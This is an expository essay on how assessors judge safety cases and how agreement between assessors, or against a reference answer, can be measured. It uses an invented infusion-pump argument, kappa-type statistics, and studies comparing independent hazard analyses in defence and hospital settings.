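# Can There Be a Reference Answer for a Safety Argument?

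## What a safety argument claims and what an assessor judges

A safety case is the set of documents in which an organisation explains why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its central part is the safety argument, the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim of safety. It also contains the evidence and a description of the system and its setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and medical devices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. "Assurance case" is the general term for this kind of document, whether it concerns safety or another property such as security.

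An older way to give assurance is to follow a standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, discusses DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. They set 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. The writer of a safety case has to provide that explanation. Rushby divides a safety case into a claim about the system, evidence about how people designed and built it, and a structured argument that the evidence is sufficient. Because engineers cannot foresee every circumstance a system will meet, the argument is almost never a proof. It is inductive, meaning that its premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but do not guarantee it.

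The developer or operator writes the safety case, and somebody independent of the project judges it. *Safety Demonstration* (Hauge, Katta and colleagues, 2018) counts any such person as an assessor, whether they work for the vendor, the utility, a third party or a regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. Its current guidance to manufacturers is *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). Outside reviewers have also begun to examine AI developers' safety documents, as in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

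How closely to examine a safety case is itself a judgement. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors (ISAs), bases the effort on how likely the case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The risk claimed in the case is the wrong guide, because a large mistake may have made the figure very low, and an assessor who relaxes because of that figure may well miss the mistake. Assessors also cannot read everything, and deciding what to leave unexamined is among the main difficulties that Hauge and colleagues report from interviews with nuclear regulators and their technical support organisations.

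### Hazard analysis and safety argument

Anyone arguing that a system is safe first needs a hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways the system could cause harm, usually followed by a rating of each. Feakins and colleagues give the standard vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers have several methods for the search. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could produce it, and in a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each component and work out what would happen if it failed.

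This work produces a list of hazards with ratings. The safety argument gives reasons to think that the controls on each hazard are good enough, so an argument that proceeds hazard by hazard can be no better than the list. The FDA recommends that manufacturers add a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, describe what such an argument might contain. To support the claim that "all the hazards are identified", they would want evidence that the method was likely to find all of them, that the team was qualified to use it, and that people made a proper effort to look for more and found none. Such evidence gives reasons to trust the search but does not show that the list is complete, and it is hard to see what could.

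### An invented example

The infusion pump in this example, its tests and all the figures are invented. Only the types of hazard come from the FDA's tables. The argument follows Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of diagramming arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a reference to a piece of evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" describes how a group of sub-claims supports the claim above them. "Context" specifies the setting in which a claim holds, and an "assumption" is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

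The pump delivers morphine into a vein. Its top claim reads: "The pump does not give a patient a harmful overdose of morphine." The context is adult surgical wards, with nurses who have had training on the pump. The strategy is to argue over each identified cause of overdose, on the assumption that the hazard analysis found all the credible ones. Three sub-claims follow, each with its evidence:

- Free flow: gravity cannot drain the drug bag into the patient. The evidence is a bench test in which engineers opened the doors of 60 pumps with a full bag hanging a metre above the outlet, and the safety clamp closed every time.
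- Running fast: the pump never exceeds the programmed flow rate by more than 5%. The evidence is a 72-hour flow test on 20 pumps.
- Programming: no entry at the keypad can set a harmful dose. The evidence is a test in which staff keyed in 400 doses above the pump's limit of 5 mg an hour, and the software blocked all of them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. One defeater for the programming sub-claim is that the nurse may enter the wrong drug concentration. The nurse enters the dose and the concentration of the drug in the bag, and the software divides the dose by the concentration to get a flow rate. Suppose the prescription is 2 mg an hour and the bag holds 10 mg per millilitre, but the nurse enters 1 mg per millilitre. The pump then runs at 2 ml an hour and the patient receives 20 mg an hour. The limit check does not trigger,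 because the dose on the screen is still 2 mg an hour. The FDA's tables list a wrongly entered concentration as a use error, so this is a fairly ordinary way for a pump to go wrong.

All 400 test results are still true, but the step from the results to the sub-claim fails. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls this undercutting in its advice to reviewers. In a rebuttal, someone brings evidence for the opposite claim, such as a report of a patient who received an overdose in just this way. The same standard uses the two words in different senses elsewhere, which the working group acknowledges in a footnote. Two reviewers could therefore find the same flaw in the pump and give it different names.

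### Kelly's four stages of review

Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed in 2007 that assessors review an argument in four stages: comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and criticism and defeat. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has adopted the scheme. Each stage depends on the one before it and requires more effort and knowledge of the field. If an argument fails badly at one stage, there may be little point in continuing to the next.

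Comprehension means finding out what the argument is. This takes little work with a GSN diagram, and parts of the task have a right answer. If the pump's author had written "All causes of overdose are under control" in the strategy box, any competent reader could tell that a claim was in the wrong place. But when a case is written in free prose, reviewers complain of having to do "industrial archaeology" to extract the argument, and two reviewers may extract different arguments.

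Well-formedness concerns only the argument's structure. In a well-formed argument, no claim ends up supporting itself, every claim has something beneath it, and every piece of evidence connects to the argument. If the 72-hour flow test were removed from the pump's case, the running-fast sub-claim would have no support, which a short program could detect. The result does not depend on who checks. It also reveals very little about safety, since the pump's argument is well formed despite its concentration problem. That limit matters more now that software can write the documents. A tidy structure used to be some sign that the people who wrote the argument had thought it through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent with no human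 understanding behind them.

At the stage of expressive sufficiency, the reviewer asks whether the author has said enough for a reader to follow the reasoning. The pump's top claim includes the term "harmful" overdose, but the context doesn't define harmful. A reader might also ask why the software limit is 5 mg an hour and whether that figure holds for a frail patient of 45 kg. It is a fact that the definition is missing, but whether the omission matters depends partly on the reader, because a specialist in pain medicine may fill the gap without noticing it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about a published argument for frontier AI, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. GSN permits a direct link from claim to evidence, so in that notation such a jump could pass a check of form and still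 leave the reader unconvinced.

Under criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists six attributes to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. For the pump, a reviewer considering coverage could ask whether free flow, fast running and bad programming are the only routes to an overdose. The FDA's tables also include a patient who requests too many extra doses, which matters if the pump has a button for them. A reviewer considering relevance could ask whether the engineers ran the flow test on the software version the company now wants to sell.

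Some of what an assessor judges can be checked. Once a reviewer has named the concentration defeater, an engineer can enter the wrong value and see in a few minutes whether the software flags it. No comparable test shows that the argument has no other defeaters. The working group concedes that in theory someone can always find a new fact that undercuts an inductive step, and it advises reviewers to use judgement about when to stop looking. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed approach to assessing inductive arguments, and notes that people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. According to Gao and colleagues, the usual way of building a case encourages this tendency, because people work from the claim to the evidence even though the logic runs from the evidence to the claim.

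The working group adds an audit of the evidence to Kelly's four stages. In the audit, the reviewer checks that the test reports exist and support the conclusions the author draws from them. The reviewer can confirm from the records whether engineers tested 60 pumps or 16, but judges whether 60 is enough at the criticism and defeat stage.

### Four things a reference answer could be

A reference answer is the response that a scorer treats as correct when marking a person's or a machine's response. A safety case has at least four possible reference answers, and each answers a different question.

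One question is whether the system is safe. This is a fact about the pump and the wards where nurses use it, and nobody can observe it directly at the time of the assessment. Rushby (2020) writes in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that full knowledge would require omniscience, so people have to settle for well-justified belief. Some evidence comes later, once systems are in use. The FDA uses data from pumps already on the market to check the arguments it receives, and an accident can refute a claim. Gao and colleagues recount that engineers at Fukushima knew of the tsunami hazard and had a seawall against it, but they had underestimated the worst case, and the waves reached 13 to 14 metres. A record without accidents is much weaker evidence, especially for a new system whose worst failures are rare.

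A second candidate is whether the argument is adequate, meaning that the argument and evidence presented are enough to establish the claim. A pump can be safe even when the argument for its safety is inadequate. Suppose one hospital stocks morphine in a single concentration and locks that value into its pumps. The concentration error cannot happen there, so the pump may be safe, but the argument is inadequate because it omits this arrangement. An assessor would be right to reject the argument, but a scorer who went by the hospital's accident record would mark that assessor wrong. A careful argument with good evidence can also lead to a false conclusion, because it is inductive.

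Adequacy is also not a simple yes-or-no question. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) distinguishes an argument that is valid but still lacks support from one that is sound. The pump's argument would be valid but lack support if the flow test had not yet taken place. Assessors can also ask for more information instead of accepting or rejecting an argument. For most infusion pumps, the FDA formally decides whether a new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, which is different from deciding whether its safety argument is adequate. Comparison with a model argument does not establish adequacy either, since Gao and colleagues expect different teams to produce different structures from the same input, and more than one of them can be valid.

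The reference answer could instead be a list of the hazards in the system or the flaws in the argument. Each entry can be checked in a way that a verdict on the whole argument cannot, as the concentration defeater shows. But the list may be incomplete. The FDA presents its tables of pump hazards as examples and tells manufacturers to look for more, so a reviewer who reports something not on the list may have made a mistake or may have found something the list missed. The scorer also needs a rule for what counts as the same item, such as whether "programming error" matches "nurse enters wrong concentration".

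The last candidate is a rating, either of a hazard's risk or of the assessor's confidence. A risk rating for the concentration error needs an estimate of how often nurses make it and how badly it harms patients. Confidence is a property of the assessor, and it can vary while the decision stays the same. Hauge and colleagues describe a framework called Trust-IT that rates decision and confidence on separate scales. It has four grades of decision (acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable) and six of confidence, from "for sure" down to a lack of confidence. In their own method, the assessor can put a number on confidence in the evidence, which they call subjective and intend only as an aid to reaching a conclusion. Two assessors might both find the pump's argument tolerable, one for sure and the other with very low confidence. Whether they agree depends on whether the reference answer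 is a decision or a degree of confidence.

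## How agreement between assessors is measured

The right measure of agreement depends on the form of the answer. A verdict such as accept or reject is a category, a risk rating is a step on an ordered scale, a confidence score is a number, and a list of hazards is a set. Measures exist for each of these. Researchers developed most of them for studies in which people label many patients or sentences, and some work poorly when assessors judge only a few long documents.

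### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. In a hypothetical case, two assessors read the same 100 safety arguments and each accepts 90.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (82 + 2) / 100, or 84%. Two assessors who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither has read the arguments. If each assessor accepted 90 arguments at random, they would both accept about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore agree on about 82%, two percentage points less than the real assessors did.

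Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the two assessors, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Kappa is suitable when exactly two assessors sort the same items into unordered categories.

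With acceptance rates this high, kappa depends entirely on how many of the rejections match. Each assessor rejects ten arguments, and one match would be expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if one rejection matches, 0.11 if two do, 0.22 if three do, and 1 only if all ten do. A and B rejected 18 different arguments between them, and both rejected two of these. Regulators should probably look at matching rejections, because an assessor's job is to catch bad arguments.

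### When one verdict dominates

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most items. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several measures of agreement on hypothetical tables. Two raters who each say yes about half the time and agree on 85 of 100 items get a kappa of 0.70. Two others also agree on 85, but one says yes to 85 items and the other to 90, and their kappa is 0.32. In another table, the raters agree on 90 items but kappa is −0.05, because they never agree on a no.

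Kappa can also be higher when two raters differ more in strictness, which few people who use it would want. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, their kappa is 0.13 when they say yes to 60 and 70 items, but 0.26 when they say yes to 60 and 30. The second kappa is higher because the agreement expected by chance is lower.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives two possible reasons why one answer dominates: that answer may really be more common, or a rater may tend to favour it. The difference matters a lot for safety arguments, where an acceptance rate of 90% could mean that developers submit good arguments or that assessors hardly ever reject one, and kappa does not distinguish the two.

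Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two possible answers it sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average acceptance rate. This value is small when one answer dominates. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) instead fixes chance agreement at one half, which makes it 2Po − 1. The choice of statistic can change how strong the agreement appears. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate language models' judgments, annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. For that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

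But AC1 has a weakness of its own. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that it can be positive even when annotators answer independently of each other, as long as they share a strong preference for one answer. The same holds for PABAK. The effect is easy to work out for the invented case:

| Measure | The two assessors | Two assessors who each accept 90% at random |
|---|---|---|
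| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.64 |

An AC1 of 0.80 is therefore very weak evidence that A and B can recognise the same bad arguments. Menzner and Leidner think these measures are for different things. They advise researchers to choose the main one in advance and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures because nearly every answer in an AI safety evaluation can be the same.

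A simpler remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict. For acceptances, this means doubling the number of arguments both assessors accepted and dividing by the total number of acceptances they gave. A and B score 164 / 180 = 91% on acceptances and 4 / 20 = 20% on rejections. I know of no single coefficient that shows the problem as clearly.

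### Ordered scales, larger panels and scores

On an ordered scale some disagreements are worse than others. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each pair of ratings a weight w that grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

On Trust-IT's four-grade scale of decisions, linear weights make a disagreement between the two extremes, acceptable and rejectable, count three times as much as one between neighbouring grades. Quadratic weights make it count nine times as much. The same ratings can produce different values of weighted kappa, so a value is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which weights they used.

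Fleiss' kappa is for panels of three or more. Agreement on an item is the share of pairs of assessors who agree, so if four out of five accept an argument, six of the ten possible pairs agree and the item scores 0.6. Po is the average over all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of the panel's pooled answers. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every item needs the same number of ratings, which can be hard to arrange when assessors are busy.

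Krippendorff's alpha does not have that restriction, so it suits a panel in which not everyone reads everything. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between ratings of the same item, and De is the average distance between ratings drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For categories it is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numbers it is often the squared difference.

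For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it in general terms as a ratio:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

When assessors score safety arguments, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) separates real differences between the arguments from variance due to the assessors and random error. One version measures consistency and ignores any constant difference between assessors, while another measures absolute agreement and takes that difference into account. Suppose one assessor scores three arguments 50, 60 and 70, and another scores them 60, 70 and 80. The consistency ICC is 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. If the pass mark is 65, the stricter assessor passes one argument and the other passes two. Liljequist and colleagues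 recommend reporting both versions when there is such a bias.

A panel's average score is more reliable than one member's score because individual errors partly cancel. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, while the ICC for the panel's mean grade was 0.802. The single-annotator figure is the relevant one when one assessor decides alone. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters, each with reliability r, as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three raters at 0.57 would reach 0.80.

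A version of the base-rate problem also affects scores. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports on two annotators who rated the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, yet alpha was −0.043. This is probably because nearly all the scores were close together, which left little difference between items for the annotators to agree about.

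### Overlap between lists

When assessors produce lists, the usual figure is the overlap, and its size depends on the denominator. Suppose two assessors each list 20 flaws in an argument and have 10 in common. At least three figures are possible:

- 10 of 20, or 50%, is the share of one assessor's list that the other also found.
- 10 of 30, or 33%, is the share of all the different flaws that both found.
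- 10 of 40, or 25%, is the number of shared flaws divided by the total number of entries on the two lists. On this count, even identical lists would score only 50%.

The 33% figure is the Jaccard index, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) calls proportional overlap. In the paper's example, one rater picks blue, yellow and brown and another picks blue and green, so they share one of the four colours picked. The Dice coefficient instead doubles the number of shared items and divides by the combined length of the lists, which turns the 33% into 50%. It equals the F1 score common in AI benchmarks, where one list is treated as correct.

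Measures of overlap differ more when the assessors' lists are unequal in length. If one assessor lists 10 flaws and the other lists the same 10 plus 30 more, the overlap is 100% of the short list and 25% of the long one, and the Dice coefficient is 40%. A reader who sees only "40% overlap" can't tell whether the assessors contradicted each other or one of them searched for longer.

None of these figures corrects for chance agreement, which requires knowing how many items both assessors considered and left out. On a checklist of 100 possible flaws, the two assessors with 20 flaws each would agree on 10 ticked boxes and 70 empty ones, so raw agreement would be 80% and kappa 0.38. If the checklist had 1,000 entries and the assessors ticked the same boxes, raw agreement would be 98% and kappa 0.49.

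Menzner and Leidner make this point with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which animal it shows, but they all agree that it shows no other, so adding irrelevant animals to the form raises agreement. In their counterexample, an aircraft engineer who leaves a box empty on an inspection checklist has found that a defect is absent, and agreement about that is worth counting. The difference is whether the assessors considered each item. An open search for hazards has no form, so researchers mostly work with overlap. They can also use overlap to estimate how many hazards everyone missed, a technique known as capture-recapture.

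### Verbal labels and small samples

Papers often describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. They based these boundaries on personal opinion and gave no evidence for them. Fleiss proposed a different scale, with anything below 0.40 poor and anything above 0.75 excellent. Krippendorff's convention requires an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions down to 0.667. A value of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

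Fixed labels also don't account for the difficulty of the task. Suppose two assessors each choose the right category 85% of the time, the categories are equally common, and their errors are independent and evenly spread. Their kappa is about 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten, so their agreement would be labelled moderate in one study and substantial in the other, even though their skill is the same.

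Small samples make the labels even less reliable. Even with 100 arguments, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for A and B's kappa at roughly −0.14 to 0.36, which runs from worse than chance to "fair". If two assessors each reject one of ten arguments, kappa is 1 when they reject the same argument and −0.11 when they reject different ones. If both accept all ten, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a medical review, some pairs of reviewers screened as few as two to ten articles, and kappa was undefined for two pairs who had agreed to exclude every article in their batch.

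Studies with a single safety case are the hardest to summarise in this way. For one item and J assessors, Fleiss' kappa is always −1 / (J − 1), unless the panel is unanimous, in which case it is undefined. Five assessors get −0.25 whether they split four to one or three to two, so the raw split is more informative. The number of assessors matters too. With only two, a confidence interval calculated over items includes the uncertainty from the choice of arguments but not from the choice of assessors.

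### Reliability and validity

All these measures can describe reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent assessments give the same result. Validity is the degree to which an assessment captures what it is meant to capture. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat agreement between two raters as a matter of reliability, and agreement between a rater and a gold standard, or reference answer, as a matter of validity. The calculation can be the same for both. If B in the invented case were an answer key, 0.11 would measure A's validity, although an unreliable key would limit how well A could score.

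Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, distinguish three grades of reliability. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, use them in work on automated vehicles:

- R1: a rerun of the same analysis gives the same result, as when the same team does it again.
- R2: different teams get the same result with the same method and data.
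- R3: different teams get the same result with the same scope and objectives, but choose their own methods and data.

A study of R2 removes some of the disagreement that would appear in R3, so a high figure for R2 does not guarantee that teams left to themselves would agree. A compulsory method could also bring results closer together without ensuring that they were accurate, as a review of risk analyses cited by Khastgir and colleagues pointed out. If every team assessing the infusion pump used a checklist that left out the wrongly entered drug concentration, they might agree perfectly even though the pump could deliver ten times the prescribed dose.

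Low agreement is also ambiguous. The two assessors who listed 20 flaws each, with 10 in common, may have found 30 real flaws between them. In that case, every entry is correct and both lists are incomplete. Opposite verdicts on the same argument are harder to reconcile, since only one can be right if both assessors apply the same standard of adequacy.

Validity also requires that there be something to be right about. According to Aven and Heide, the meaning of reliability and validity depends on the approach to risk analysis. A risk figure that estimates how often nurses enter the wrong concentration can be closer to or further from the real frequency. In a Bayesian approach, a probability expresses the analyst's own uncertainty, and Aven, Andersen and colleagues hold in *Risk Analysis Foundations* (2015) that such a probability has no true value. Two analysts with different background knowledge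 could then give different figures without either being mistaken. Aven and colleagues add that judging something safe enough depends partly on values, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the pump and still reach different verdicts.

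## Do independent teams find the same hazards

Most projects carry out only one hazard analysis, so nobody can tell how different the list of hazards would have been if another team had done the work. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a case in which two contractors competing for the same UK Ministry of Defence equipment contract each had to look for the hazards, which gave the Ministry two lists to compare.

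### Two contractors and one requirement

The equipment was for a mobile platform on land, and the paper gives few other details about it. Both contractors had the same user requirement and safety standard, but each developed its own design. Both used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and asks how each part could deviate from its intended behaviour and what would follow. They also used checklists and their experience of similar projects. The ministry's assessor considered the main safety engineers on both sides competent, and the contractors recorded almost the same effort on three related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours. Differences between their lists are therefore hard to attribute to effort or skill.

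An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase. One contractor had 45 hazards and the other had 33, and the auditor found 22 in common. That makes 56 different hazards, of which 39% were on both lists. A second auditor, who had not seen these results, compared the lists again at the end of the phase. The contractors now had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which is 76% of the 46 different hazards.

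The midpoint figures leave out some enhancements that the ministry considered and later abandoned. The contractors agreed even less on those. One listed a single extra hazard, the other listed seven, and none matched.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the overlap grew because the analyses had matured. One list had shrunk by five hazards and the other had grown by eight. Their explanation is plausible, but the auditor had also changed, and the second one may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

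Some of the differences were legitimate, because the contractors had different designs and a hazard in one might not exist in the other. Even so, the ministry told the winning contractor about some potential omissions. The ministry's assessor had judged that the safety work in both submissions exceeded the minimum requirement, so a hazard list could apparently pass while missing hazards that a competitor had found.

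The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 matched hazards, or 66%. Their ratings differed by one level for seven hazards and by two levels for three. For the remaining two, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the discrepancies had a reasonable explanation. For example, one design used more toxic materials than the other, so the same hazard was more harmful in that design.

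### Estimating what both teams missed

Capture-recapture, the technique for estimating how many hazards are on neither list, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

In the defence study, the first contractor had found 22 of the 33 hazards on the second contractor's midpoint list, or two thirds. If that list was a fair sample of all the hazards, the first contractor had found about two thirds of them. Its 45 hazards would then imply a total of 67.5. The general formula is:

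N = N1 × N2 / N12

N1 and N2 are the lengths of the two lists, and N12 is the number of hazards on both. The two estimates are:

- Midpoint: 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5, so between 11 and 12 hazards were on neither list.
- End: 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, so less than one hazard was on neither list.

By the end, on this estimate, each contractor had found between 85% and 88% of the hazards.

The method depends on the two searches being independent. A hazard that one team finds must be no more likely than any other to turn up on the other team's list. Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 20, all of them among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30. The first team may have found everything, or the second team may have worked hastily and found only the easy hazards.

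A made-up case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a system has 40 hazards. Both teams find the 20 obvious ones, and each team has a 20% chance of finding each of the 20 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 24 hazards, about 21 of which are on both lists. Together the lists contain about 27 different hazards, so about 13 are missed. But the formula estimates a total of about 28, which suggests that the search is nearly complete.

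The contractors worked under one standard with similar methods, so they very likely found the same hazards easy to identify, which makes the estimate too low. The difference between their designs pushes the estimate up, because a hazard that exists in only one design cannot appear on both lists. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the estimate of 46.9 is not good evidence that only one hazard remained.

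### Who decides that two hazards are the same

All these figures depend on somebody deciding which entries match. Caseley and colleagues sort the auditors' decisions into four classes:

| Class | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording and meaning are equivalent | "Inadvertent operation" of a function, and the same function "inadvertently activated" |
| 2 | The wording differs but the intent is clearly the same | "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" |
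| 3 | One entry corresponds to several, or several to several | "Human error" on one list, and on the other a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications |
| 4 | There is no match | Excessive vibration, which only one contractor listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other listed |

Even the second class is not entirely clear. "Exposure to excessive noise" describes a danger to the operator's hearing, but "high audible noise level" could also cover the separate danger of noise revealing a position to the enemy.

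The third class gave the auditors the most trouble, and how they handled it can greatly change the results. Suppose one team lists ten hazards, three of which concern training, working conditions and manuals. Another team lists eight, including "human error", and five of the other entries match. If the auditor merges the three into one and matches it to "human error", each list has eight entries, six of them shared, and capture-recapture gives an estimated total of about 11 hazards. If the auditor decides that "human error" is too vague to match anything, the estimate is 16. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is subjective and that their estimate is good only if there were few such cases. They did not have both auditors match the same pair of lists, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the contractors and how much from the auditors.

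Software that compares analyses has the same problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses several language models to analyse a system and then compares their results. An early version counted two entries as a match only if they had the same identifier, so it reported 100% disagreement when the models had used different names for the same component. The next version counted shared words, but for most kinds of entry its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison based on meaning. Tetteh and colleagues treat the comparison by meaning as an upper bound, so the real match rate is somewhere in the wide range between the two.

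A language model can also do the matching. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of hazard warnings for robots, a model's decisions on 100 scenarios agreed with the majority view of human judges with a kappa of 0.90. But the model classed a tea towel across a microwave door and a sponge inside the door as different hazards, while people saw both as a foreign object obstructing the door.

Either answer could be right, because the right level of detail depends on how the list will be used. If it is used to choose safety measures, two entries could count as the same hazard when the same measure would deal with both. The towel and the sponge would then be one hazard, while the two noise entries would become separate, because ear defenders do not stop an enemy from hearing the equipment.

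### A common failure that two hospital teams missed

A hospital comparison found much less overlap than the defence study. In 2009, two groups of staff at different hospitals in one English National Health Service trust each carried out a failure modes and effects analysis. Both groups analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and they divided the process into similar main steps. Each group listed 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 were on both lists.

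The published overlap is 17%, because 17 of the 100 entries on the two lists were failures that both groups found. This total counts each shared failure twice. There were 83 different failures, so both groups found about 20% of them. The groups also scored their failures markedly differently and so ranked them in a different order of priority. Real differences between the hospitals may explain some of the disagreement, but the hospitals belonged to the same trust and used the same drugs, so this probably does not explain why four fifths of the failures were on only one list.

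*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared both analyses with incidents that staff had reported to the trust. The database held 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Thirteen were of types the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a vein instead of the mouth. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most commonly reported failure. The records went back three years, so the trust already had this information when the teams met.

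No measure of agreement could have revealed this. If both teams had thought of omitted doses, the overlap would have been 18 of 84 failures instead of 17 of 83, a difference of about one percentage point. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, which suggests that 64 failures were on neither list. That estimate is a useful warning, but it does not identify the missing failures or show that one of them happens more often than anything on the lists.

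The incident database is also an incomplete answer key. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Another study found that spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. The database is therefore better for finding omissions than for showing that an entry was unnecessary. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health professionals to review the results. Only three replied, but one noticed that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

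### Experiments and comparisons in process plants

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), a dissertation on industrial safety, Jouko Suokas compared the findings of analysts who had studied the same object separately, and also checked those findings against actual accidents. The analysts used HAZOP and work safety analysis, which looks for hazards in people's tasks.

According to Caseley and colleagues, Suokas measured reliability as the number of hazards one person or team found, divided by the number that everyone in the experiment found. For HAZOP, this ratio reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when the count included deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and constant features of the workplace that made accidents more likely. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

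Suokas's measure needs careful reading because it is not a measure of overlap. Two teams with lists of equal length and nothing in common would each score 50%. The defence and hospital results look very different depending on the measure:

| | Defence, midpoint | Defence, end | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on each list | 45 and 33 | 40 and 41 | 50 and 50 |
| Entries on both lists | 22 | 35 | 17 |
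| Share of different entries on both lists | 39% | 76% | 20% |
| Suokas's reliability for each team | 80% and 59% | 87% and 89% | 60% and 60% |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 67.5 | 46.9 | 147 |

The hospital teams score 60% on Suokas's measure, even though most of what each team found was missing from the other's list.

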